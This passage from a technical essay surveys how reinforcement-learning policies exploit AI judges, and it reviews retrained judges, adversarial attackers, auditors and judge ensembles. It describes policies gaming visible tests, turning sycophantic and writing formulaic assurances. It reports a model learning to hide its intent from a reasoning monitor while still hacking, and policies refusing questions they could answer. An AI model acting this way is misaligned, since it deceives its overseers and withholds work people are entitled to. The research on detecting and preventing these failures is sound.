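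Policies also did best when they restarted from the original model in each round. Those that continued from the previous round often never recovered from earlier overoptimization. When the judge trained on an even sample of the data, continued policies overoptimized again in round two, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. With the same sampling, restarted policies improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, which left the policy's answers too uniform for further training to change them much. Policies that started each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

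Uniform answers also make poor training data for the judge. Both answers in a pair come from the same policy, so if every answer ends with the same confident but unsupported claim, the label for each pair depends only on other differences between the answers, and the judge learns nothing about the claim. A developer can avoid this by pairing some of the policy's latest answers with answers from earlier checkpoints.

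Restarting is less attractive in a long run, because a developer who has spent weeks on one policy may not want to discard it. The whole procedure used 24,000 steps of policy training, but the final restarted policy had trained for only 6,000. Only the judge's data accumulated over the rounds, so the procedure amounts to repeating a short run with better judges. The results suggest the less drastic approach of saving checkpoints and, after updating the judge, resuming from one that predates the exploit.

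Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four under every design. Label errors can't explain it, because the labels matched the gold standard exactly. It must come from the limits of small judges, the use of only a few thousand comparisons, or the length of each round. With 6,000 steps between updates, a policy has ample time to find the latest judge's remaining errors.

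Wolf and colleagues also ask whether such a loop should settle down in theory. They call a judge performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it leaves it unchanged. An existing theorem shows that repeated retraining converges quickly to one such judge if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, since a slight change in reward can make a quite different policy optimal. The loop may therefore keep moving from one exploit to another. Even a stable judge could still be wrong, because stability means only that the judge already agrees with its source of labels.

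In this study the judges were smaller than the policy and still improved from round to round. A judge can apparently keep up with a larger policy if something more capable supplies the labels. The study can't show what happens when the labeller is no better than the policy.

### Labels from code

On tasks with programmatic checks, code can supply labels at almost no cost, so developers can update the judge at every step. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, did this for mathematics problems with known answers. Their judge was a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. One step of the method, which is also called Cooper, works as follows:

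1. The policy samples 16 rollouts for each question and the judge scores them.
2. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
3. A rule-based checker looks for rollouts with the right final answer, and the method picks one of them at random.
4. An assistant model rewrites that rollout so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the checker still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
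5. The judge learns to score the original above the rewritten version. If no valid pair exists for a question, the judge skips it.

The update in the last step minimises a contrastive loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(R(correct) − R(wrong)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.31 when the judge scores the correct version one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores the wrong version one point higher. The gradient on the score difference is about 2.7 times as large in the second case, so training changes the judge most on pairs it ranks incorrectly.

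The checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects right ones. On a benchmark of 1,098 answers, half of them right, its precision was 96 per cent (345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right). Its recall was only 63 per cent, because it missed 204 of the 549 right answers, usually when it could not extract an answer from an unusual format. The method can therefore use accepted answers as positive examples, but the rejected ones include too many right answers to be good negative examples. For this reason, Hong and colleagues have an assistant write the wrong answers instead of using the policy's rejected rollouts.

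The 96 per cent precision holds only when about half of the answers are right. If the checker's error rates stayed the same on hard problems where the policy is right one time in ten, precision would fall to about 72 per cent, and more than a quarter of the positive examples would be wrong. A developer who trains on hard prompts should measure the checker's precision on those prompts.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

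| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Judge updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints averages of 54.93 for the starting Qwen model and 38.91 for the frozen judge, but the five scores beside them average 54.57 and 29.17. The table uses the recalculated values. The frozen judge did serious damage on either figure.)

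With the frozen judge, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 58 per cent to below 52 around step 120, while the reward jumped to nearly 1. Accuracy kept rising with the updated judge, and the reward stayed around 0.5. The updated judge's advantage over rules alone was far smaller, at 58.02 against 57.48 per cent, and another random seed might reverse it. Because rules alone do almost as well on tasks like these, the experiment is mainly evidence that frequent updates can prevent a collapse. The run was also fairly short. Ten passes over 10,000 questions took about 195 steps if the batch size of 512 counts questions, as seems likely.

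The judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed, from 89.4 per cent before the run to around 89.7 per cent during it. The frozen judge, which the policy exploited badly, was the same model at 89.4 per cent. As in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how well a judge would resist exploitation. The updates must have changed how the judge scored the policy's current outputs, which the benchmark did not contain.

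In this experiment the judge and the policy were about the same size, but both the judge and the checker that labelled its examples had the reference answer. Neither had to solve the problem, so a more capable policy would not have made their work much harder. A judge grading reports without a reference answer does not have this advantage.

### What code can teach a judge about unchecked work

Hong and colleagues suggest that their principle extends to any domain with partial verification, although they list the dependence on specialised checkers as a limitation. For the sales reports, it would leave much of the problem unsolved. When an assistant alters a figure in a report, the judge learns to prefer the version with the correct figure, which the programmatic check could already recognise. If the conclusion is unsound in both versions, the loss does almost nothing to change how the judge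 scores it.

The assistant could instead alter the conclusion, for example by replacing a cause that the table supports with one that it doesn't. But no program can confirm that the original conclusion was sound or that the change made it worse. A developer can get a reliable label by swapping the sales table for another company's and leaving the report unchanged, because the conclusions will then almost certainly not follow from the data. This teaches the judge to compare the text with the table, but not to spot a subtler error, such as blaming a fall in revenue on a price rise that came a month after the fall began.

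Practice on checkable tasks might also improve a judge on uncheckable ones. Moonshot AI's technical report on its language model Kimi K2 (2025) describes using verifiable signals to update a critic that judges open-ended answers. This could work if both kinds of task require the same skill, such as tracing a claim back to its evidence, but not if the critic learns only what correct mathematics looks like. A developer can test this by comparing the judge's verdicts on conclusions with an analyst's, before and after a series of updates on checkable problems. Improvement on the checkable problems alone would not show whether the judge had improved on uncheckable ones.

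### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

A developer who uses a prompted judge can change its instructions. If the policy starts to generalise from nine customers, for example, the developer can add a criterion on sample size to the rubric. The change is quick and easy to reverse, and anyone can read it. It can also fix misspecified criteria, which retraining the judge on those criteria would not. DR Tulu (2025), a project to train a research agent, automates these changes with rubrics that evolve during the run in response to the policy's answers.

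An automated process still has to select which criteria to add, and a language model can only propose criteria for faults it detects. Comparing several rollouts side by side helps it detect faults that appear in some of them, but the comparison won't reveal a fault they all share.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts, in contract review and code assessment. No model's weights changed in these systems, so the results concern the search for better instructions rather than reinforcement learning. In one project, a judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5, and an optimizer tried to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. Six versions of the instructions gave these results:

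| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Reasoning steps to verify the rating | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

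Wahi concludes that changing the rubric's criteria achieved nothing and that only the structural change in round 6 worked. The numbers are too small to support this firmly. Out of 54 directories, the first and last rounds differ by three, and rounds 2 to 5 each differ from the original by at most two.

Instructions tuned on 15 directories reached 80 per cent agreement on those 15, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge agreed on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because engineers rated the 15 directories and a language model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. Even so, a developer who adjusted the rubric to a handful of recent exploits and tested it on the same ones would greatly overestimate the improvement.

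Automatic rewriting can also produce a broken rubric that measures better than a working one. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a default of 3 every time. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. A run that updates its own rubric needs simple checks for this, such as rejecting any version that leaves scores missing or gives every report the same score.

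### Labels from an attacker

All the methods so far rely on the policy to find flaws in the judge. Developers can also train a second model to look for flaws before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train this second model, the attacker, to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer of above-average score, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the judge's training data. Then they trained a new judge from scratch and repeated the process. They stopped after two rounds because the attacker no longer succeeded.

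This procedure needs no human labels because it treats strong disagreement between the two reward models as a sign of a bad answer. That assumption holds only for extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. When the attacker targeted three leading reward models, human raters confirmed 79 to 100 per cent of its successes, so some labels from such attacks would be wrong or doubtful. The attacker had 8 billion parameters and its largest target had 340 billion, so a judge's size alone evidently gives little protection against a model trained to fool it.

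Bukharin and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter judges that had been through this process to train 8-billion-parameter policies. On real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventionally trained judge. In a companion experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reference, the policy's best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a slower decline. With the conventional judge, the policy in the real-data experiment peaked after about 80 steps, so tripling the safe period still leaves it far short of a run of thousands of steps.

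The extra protection tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Each round needed another 192 GPU-hours for the attacker and 32 for the new judge. Quality was best with about 1,000 added pairs and fell with more, probably because the attacks resembled one another. The attacker searches for disagreement between the two reward models, so it can't find errors that both make.

The attacker's failure after two rounds shows only that the judge now resists this attacker. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) finds that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others, and that combining methods works better. Several of the methods need no human labels, because they alter a text in a way that can't improve it, such as inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalise the judge if its score rises. For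 the sales reports, this could teach the judge to ignore irrelevant additions, but again it could not teach the judge whether a conclusion follows from the table.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use an attacker's answers differently. They leave the judge frozen and train an auditor, a small classifier that takes the judge's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The attacker meanwhile learns to please the judge without alerting the auditor. Later, when the real policy trains, it receives the judge's score multiplied by a power of the auditor's estimate:

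reward = judge's score × (auditor's estimate)^γ

On a test set of highly scored answers, the judge gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its scores barely distinguished them. The auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer at the auditor's genuine average keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one at the exploit average keeps 4 per cent.

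The study compared this with retraining the judge. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of writing a general solution.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
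| Frozen judge alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Judge retrained by the 2025 method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained on the new attacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen judge with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining removed much of the hacking, but the policy still gamed the tests in about a third of its programming answers. A plausible reason for the auditor's advantage is that the judge's activations contain information that its single score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues instead argue that a retrained judge is a one-time fix, whereas the auditor acts throughout training. This explanation is weaker, because the auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. Together, the auditor and the frozen judge form another fixed reward, which the policy might also learn to exploit in a long enough run.

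This design is hard to combine with retraining the judge. Each update to the judge changes its activations, so the auditor would need retraining too. The auditor also needs access to those activations, so it can't be used with a judge that is available only through another company's API. An auditor trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on excessive length, but auditors trained on either of these problems worked poorly on code gaming, and vice versa. A new kind of exploit may therefore require another round of training with the attacker.

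### Moving scores and forgotten lessons

Once the judge changes during the run, rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. In the Cooper experiment, the average reward stayed near 0.5 while accuracy rose, so a developer looking only at the reward curve would have concluded that the policy was learning nothing. If the judge becomes more lenient, the reward can rise even though accuracy doesn't. A developer can separate changes in the judge from changes in the policy by rescoring the same few hundred old rollouts with every new version of the judge. If their average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.1 of any increase in reward comes from the judge.

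Updates can also change the scale of the judge's scores. A judge trained on pairs learns only from differences, so its zero point is arbitrary. GRPO removes a shift that applies to every rollout in a group, but a wider spread of scores changes the balance of a hybrid reward. If R = 0.5 × check + 0.5 × judge and an update stretches the judge's range from 0–1 to 0–2, a report whose script crashes could earn 0.5 × 2 = 1, as much as a working report with a judge score of 1. Rescaling every version of the judge to the same mean and spread on a fixed set of reports prevents this. All the rollouts in a group should also be scored by the same version, as they are in Cooper, because differences between versions would otherwise affect the advantages.

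Retraining can also make a judge forget what it learned earlier. If a judge learns to reject an exploit in the second round and sees only recent data afterwards, it may accept the exploit again by the fifth. The policy can then relearn the exploit, especially if some of its outputs still contain it. The simplest defence is to keep all the old data, as Wolf and colleagues do in their best configuration. Beigi and colleagues keep a limited store of past attacks for their auditor, give priority to those it still misses, and drop those it now detects easily. This saves space, but a dropped attack may need to return to the store later.

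Developers can also test each new version of the judge before using it in the run. A sensible test set would contain ordinary reports with trusted labels and every exploit found so far, none of which the judge has trained on. If the new version does worse than the old one, developers keep the old one. The test set must be large enough to be informative. Wahi notes that with four to eight cases, a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

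### When judge and policy share an error

The most serious danger is that the judge and policy come to agree on something false. In their general hypothesis about reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose that repeated adaptation often stabilises shared blind spots instead of removing them. As evidence that a policy can adapt to its overseer, they cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues. A monitor that read a model's reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking, but when the researchers made the monitor part of the training signal, the model could learn to hide its intent while continuing to hack. The experiment doesn't show a judge and a policy converging on the same mistake over repeated updates.

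As an example with invented numbers, suppose a language model labels sales reports for retraining the judge. Of every 1,000 reports, 100 have unsound conclusions. The labeller catches 90 of these, but the other 10 present a coincidence as a cause in a way that it labels as sound. Retraining teaches the judge to reject the kind of report the labeller catches, so the number of those halves each round, while the number it misses stays at 10.

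| Round | Recognisable errors | Convincing errors | Share of unsound reports that the labeller misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 3 | 11.25 | 10 | 47% |

The loop has reduced the number of unsound reports from 100 to about 21. But the labeller now misses nearly half of those that remain, even though its weights and instructions have not changed. It is also optimistic to assume that the number of convincing errors stays constant, since the judge rewards them. If they doubled in each round, there would be 80 by round 3 and about 91 unsound reports in total, nearly as many as at the start.

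Agreement between the judge and its labels would not reveal the problem, and could even improve as the errors they disagree on disappear. Updating the judge more often would not help either, because the new labels would have the same gap. The risk is greatest when the labeller is closely related to the policy, for instance when both started from the same model and accept the same arguments. It also applies to schemes that train an evaluator and a policy in turn, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its verifier and generator, unless some labels come from outside the pair.

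Code is less likely to share the policy's errors, but it can label only what it can check. A human analyst misses different errors from a language model, though the policy may learn to exploit those as well. If several kinds of label are used together, an error goes undetected only if all of them miss it. For the sales reports, code could label the figures, swapped tables could test whether the judge compares the text with the data, and the analyst could use their limited time to check accepted reports with unusual conclusions. Retraining the judge, however often, would still not remove an error that neither the analyst nor the labelling model can recognise.

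## Combining several judges

Retraining a judge replaces its old errors with new ones. A developer can instead have several judges score every report, hoping that a report that fools one won't fool the rest. Researchers call such a group an ensemble, or a panel or jury when its members vote. How long the ensemble stays reliable as a policy trains against it depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

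### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three judges score two sales reports from 0 to 1. Report A has sound conclusions and gets 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. Report C is unsound but persuasive and gets 1.00, 0.95 and 0.30, because only one judge notices the fault. The common rules turn these scores into the following rewards:

| Rule | Reward from scores R₁, …, R_k | Report A | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
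| Mean | (R₁ + … + R_k) / k | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Median | the middle score | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Minimum (worst case) | min(R₁, …, R_k) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus variance | mean − λ × variance, with λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | mean − std | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 1 if most scores reach 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanimous vote | 1 if all scores reach 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

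The minimum and the unanimous vote give every judge a veto. The two penalties are gentler, and their strength depends on the scale of the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports good results with λ = 0.5, but its reward models' scores had no fixed range. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the same λ deducts at most 0.125.

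Most of these rules also need judges that use the same scale. A judge trained on pairs has an arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. GRPO cancels this offset when the judges' scores are averaged, but not when the minimum is taken. If one judge scores every report on a prompt two points lower than the others do, its score may always be the minimum, and the other judges then have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty during judge training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

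Developers can also merge the judges themselves by averaging their weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_kθ_k, where the w's add up to 1

The result is one model whose score only approximates the average of the original judges' scores. The judges must have the same architecture, and in practice they usually also start from the same pretrained model, which limits how different they can be.

### What the rules cost

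With 512 reports per step, an ensemble of five judges makes 2.56 million judgments in a thousand steps, compared with 512,000 for a single judge. This takes a lot of compute if each judge reasons at length. If the vote must be unanimous, the developer can skip some judgments by calling the judges in turn and stopping at the first rejection. Weight averaging requires only one judgment per report during the run, but the developer still has to train all the judges beforehand.

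Strict rules also reject more good work. If each judge wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad reports and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones, and all these errors are independent, the rates are:

| Rule | Bad reports accepted | Good reports rejected | Share of signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.87 |
| Unanimous vote of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.72 |

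The last column is J from earlier sections, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If errors were random, a majority vote would be much better than a unanimous vote, which would barely improve on one judge. The reason to require a unanimous vote is that systematic false positives do far more damage than random errors. When judges tend to reject the same good reports, a unanimous vote rejects less than 27.1 per cent of good reports, but the rejections are concentrated in particular kinds of report.

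*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows what such losses can do to a policy. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which always earned half the reward of an accepted answer. Strict judges from four laboratories doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct answer on one dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states.

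After 120 training steps against this panel, one policy refused 85 per cent of the questions about former capitals that it could previously answer, and the other refused 95 per cent. None of these questions were in the training set. Yue and Vance found, in runs with single judges, that overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policies gave most of the answers correctly, so the knowledge had not been lost. A panel that marks down one kind of sound conclusion might similarly teach the report-writing policy to avoid it, if a vaguer sentence earns reward more reliably.

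### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat the 2022 experiments on overoptimization. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in a harder version the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five judges on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer.

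The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and each judge had 44 million. When the judges picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over single judges by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Using the judges' minimum score or penalizing variance between their scores led to no overoptimization in this test, but using the mean did when labels were noisy, because one judge's large overestimate can still raise the average.

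The ensembles worked less well in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality, whereas a single judge needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Both rules still helped when the judges had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy. This is some evidence that an ensemble can work even when its judges are not larger than the policy, although these judges had learned from the labels of a much larger model.

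Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to examine more closely where differences between judges come from. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 judges for each task and size. These judges were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet on two tasks, two judges built from different pretrained copies disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

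The researchers had 3-billion-parameter judges pick the best of several sampled summaries of online posts, then compared each pick with a summary from the starting policy. According to a larger reward model, the average single judge's pick won 85.3 per cent of the time. Ensembles of five judges reached 87.3 per cent when the judges shared their pretraining and 90 per cent when they were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, cases where quality fell while reward rose were most common with single judges and least common with separately pretrained ensembles.

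However, every judge in an ensemble can reward the same bad habit. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the judges rated general quality, and became short and left out numbers when the judges rated factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's outputs move so far from the judges' training data that the judges all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For the sales reports, a programmatic check for required figures could stop the policy from leaving them out.

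The two studies also differ on how much the cautious rules help. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between the rules, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the judges were small, so they may help mainly when individual judges are noisy, as they were when Coste and colleagues flipped some of the training labels.

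*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges several judges into one to avoid the extra compute. It copies parts of one model into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data and then averages their parameters. One general expert has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the other seven share the remaining 0.25. With a judge based on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged judge generally gave higher gold scores over 3,000 PPO steps than ensembles of four judges combined by mean, minimum or variance penalty. The gold score still fell after its peak, but it stayed well above the result with an ordinary single judge.

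### Four judges in a long run

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more varied group of judges for longer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A judge read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". In the basic version, the policy judged itself using its current weights. Its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent without reference answers, nearly as fast as that of a policy rewarded for matching them.

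The researchers then continued training far past the point where accuracy levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer must be correct and many repetitions of the final number.

To prevent this, Rentschler and Roberts added three frozen judges from other developers, two with 3 billion parameters and one with 12 billion, and averaged the log-probabilities from all four judges. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run because the policy had found templates that most of the judges scored highly.

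Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities was already a fairly cautious rule. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm is −1.16, the same as if all four had given 0.31. A plain average of the probabilities would be 0.75. One firm objection should therefore have made a solution's reward much lower, and a stricter rule might not have prevented the failure. The result shows that judges from four developers can share a weakness that the policy finds during a long run. It covers only one policy and one set of fairly small judges, so it doesn't show that every group of judges would fail.

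### How shared errors weaken an ensemble

Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad reports. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of bad reports. But if 55 per cent of the bad reports that fool any given judge fool all three, they all accept 0.2 × 0.55 = 11 per cent.

In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the 512 reports at each step are unsound, so a single judge with this error rate would grant about 41 undeserved rewards per step. A unanimous vote would grant fewer than two if the judges' errors were independent, but about 23 given the overlap. Under Lyu and colleagues' rule that halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait, a flaw that takes hold after 150 steps with one judge would take hold after 3,750 steps with independent judges, but after only about 270 with judges whose errors overlap.

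These are averages over all flaws, but a policy exploits particular ones. The vote blocks an odd phrase that fools only one judge, but it does not delay the exploitation of a confident ending that fools every judge equally often and on the same reports. How much time the vote gains therefore depends on how common the shared flaws are in the policy's output.

For graded scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. With k judges, the variance of the average score's error is

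Var(shared) + Var(own) / k

More judges shrink only the second term. This may explain why the extra judges smoothed Rentschler and Roberts's reward without preventing the collapse. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the ensemble is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.39, five judges are worth 2.0, nine are worth 2.2, and no number is worth more than 2.6.

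The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three datasets, and on one it scored 84.2 per cent to the panel's 77.7. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which may explain some of the shared errors.

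Kohli did not train a policy against the panel. Afrin and Shihab came closer to training conditions by having five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The group's choice was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than an average single judge's, and none of the more elaborate rules for combining the judges reliably beat the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules.

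### Whether better judges share more errors

A developer might expect stronger judges to make an ensemble safer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a trend that partly works against this. They compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions, using the measure

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

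Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Without correcting for this, two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

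*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a separate analysis. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about 2 points. The paper's regression predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would agree on about 74 per cent of their joint errors. The predicted figure is about 54 per cent for two models from the same company that are both one standard deviation below average.

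These studies measured errors in answering questions, but the errors carry over to judging. Without a reference answer, a judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A strong policy may therefore share errors with every strong judge in the ensemble.

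Better judges are still worth having, because they make fewer errors in total. If each judge accepts 10 per cent of bad reports instead of 20, and the overlap rises from 55 to 80 per cent, a unanimous vote accepts 8 per cent instead of 11. But the vote then reduces a single judge's rate of accepting bad reports by a factor of only 1.25, down from 1.8. Adding a second and third judge may therefore help less as judges improve.

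### Sending disagreements to review

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so developers can send those reports to an analyst. If the reward is the mean of the verdicts, a bad report that two of three judges accept still earns a high reward, which the analyst can correct. If the reward requires a unanimous vote, that report already earns nothing, so the review mainly restores the reward for good reports that one judge rejected.

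In the example with the 55 per cent overlap, every bad report that a unanimous vote rewards has fooled all the judges, so none would go to review. Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit is general. If every judge overrates a report by the same amount, their scores are identical to those for a report that really is that much better. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs outside evidence of quality.

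Two strong judges can agree on a wrong verdict. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, uses Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to decide whether an agent cheated. They agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. People then labelled 31 deliberately difficult cases. The two judges agreed on 23 of these, but their verdict matched the human one in only 18 of those 23. Their usual error rate should be lower.

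Disagreement between judges also may not show which reports are most useful for retraining. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. This may be because those judges shared one pretrained model. Disagreement is more useful as a sign that the policy is producing outputs unlike those the judges were trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues found that judges agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's summaries as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

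An analyst with time to review 50 reports could choose 25 on which the judges disagreed and 25 at random from those that every judge accepted. The analyst can find errors that all the judges share only in the random sample.

### Which differences between judges help most

The easiest way to vary the judges is to fine-tune them with different random seeds. Using judges with different pretraining helps more, and using different model families helps even more, but Kohli's nine judges and Rentschler and Roberts's four still had much in common. Most such models are trained on similar text and may rate the same arguments highly.

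Giving a judge different information probably helps more than adding another model. Rentschler and Roberts returned to using the policy as its own judge and included the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when they did this for 10 per cent of the problems, and slipped only slightly with 1 per cent. Adding three judges had not kept accuracy stable. The sales reports have no answer key, but a developer could give one judge the analyst's notes on a sample of the tables. Another judge could see the conclusions as a bare list next to the data, without the prose that makes them persuasive.

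Judges can also differ in how they check. One might read the report while another writes a script to test each causal claim, for instance by checking whether the price rise came before revenue fell. A confident ending to the report doesn't affect the script's output. This kind of variety should reduce shared errors the most, since the two methods fail for different reasons, but none of these experiments tested it on open-ended reports. It also helps much less if the model that writes the script has already read and believed the report.

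A developer can estimate the benefit of an ensemble before a run by collecting bad reports that fool one judge and counting how many fool the whole ensemble. If one in ten does, the ensemble could delay exploitation about tenfold. If nine in ten do, the ensemble will barely delay exploitation, and the developer would do better to use the compute for a different kind of check. The developer needs to repeat the count during the run because the overlap is likely to grow as the policy adapts.

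## Using a judge stronger than the policy

Adding more judges does little to correct errors they all share. A developer can instead use the compute for one judge that makes fewer errors, usually a model more capable than the policy. Most judges in the experiments so far were small, so a stronger one might have been more reliable. In other experiments, stronger judges reduced and delayed reward hacking, but a policy could still fool a judge far more capable than itself.

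### What makes a judge stronger

A judge may be stronger than the policy because it is a larger model, reasons more before each verdict, or agrees better with experts.

A larger model usually knows more and can solve harder problems. Judges tend to accept the mistakes they would make themselves, so a larger judge should accept fewer mistakes.

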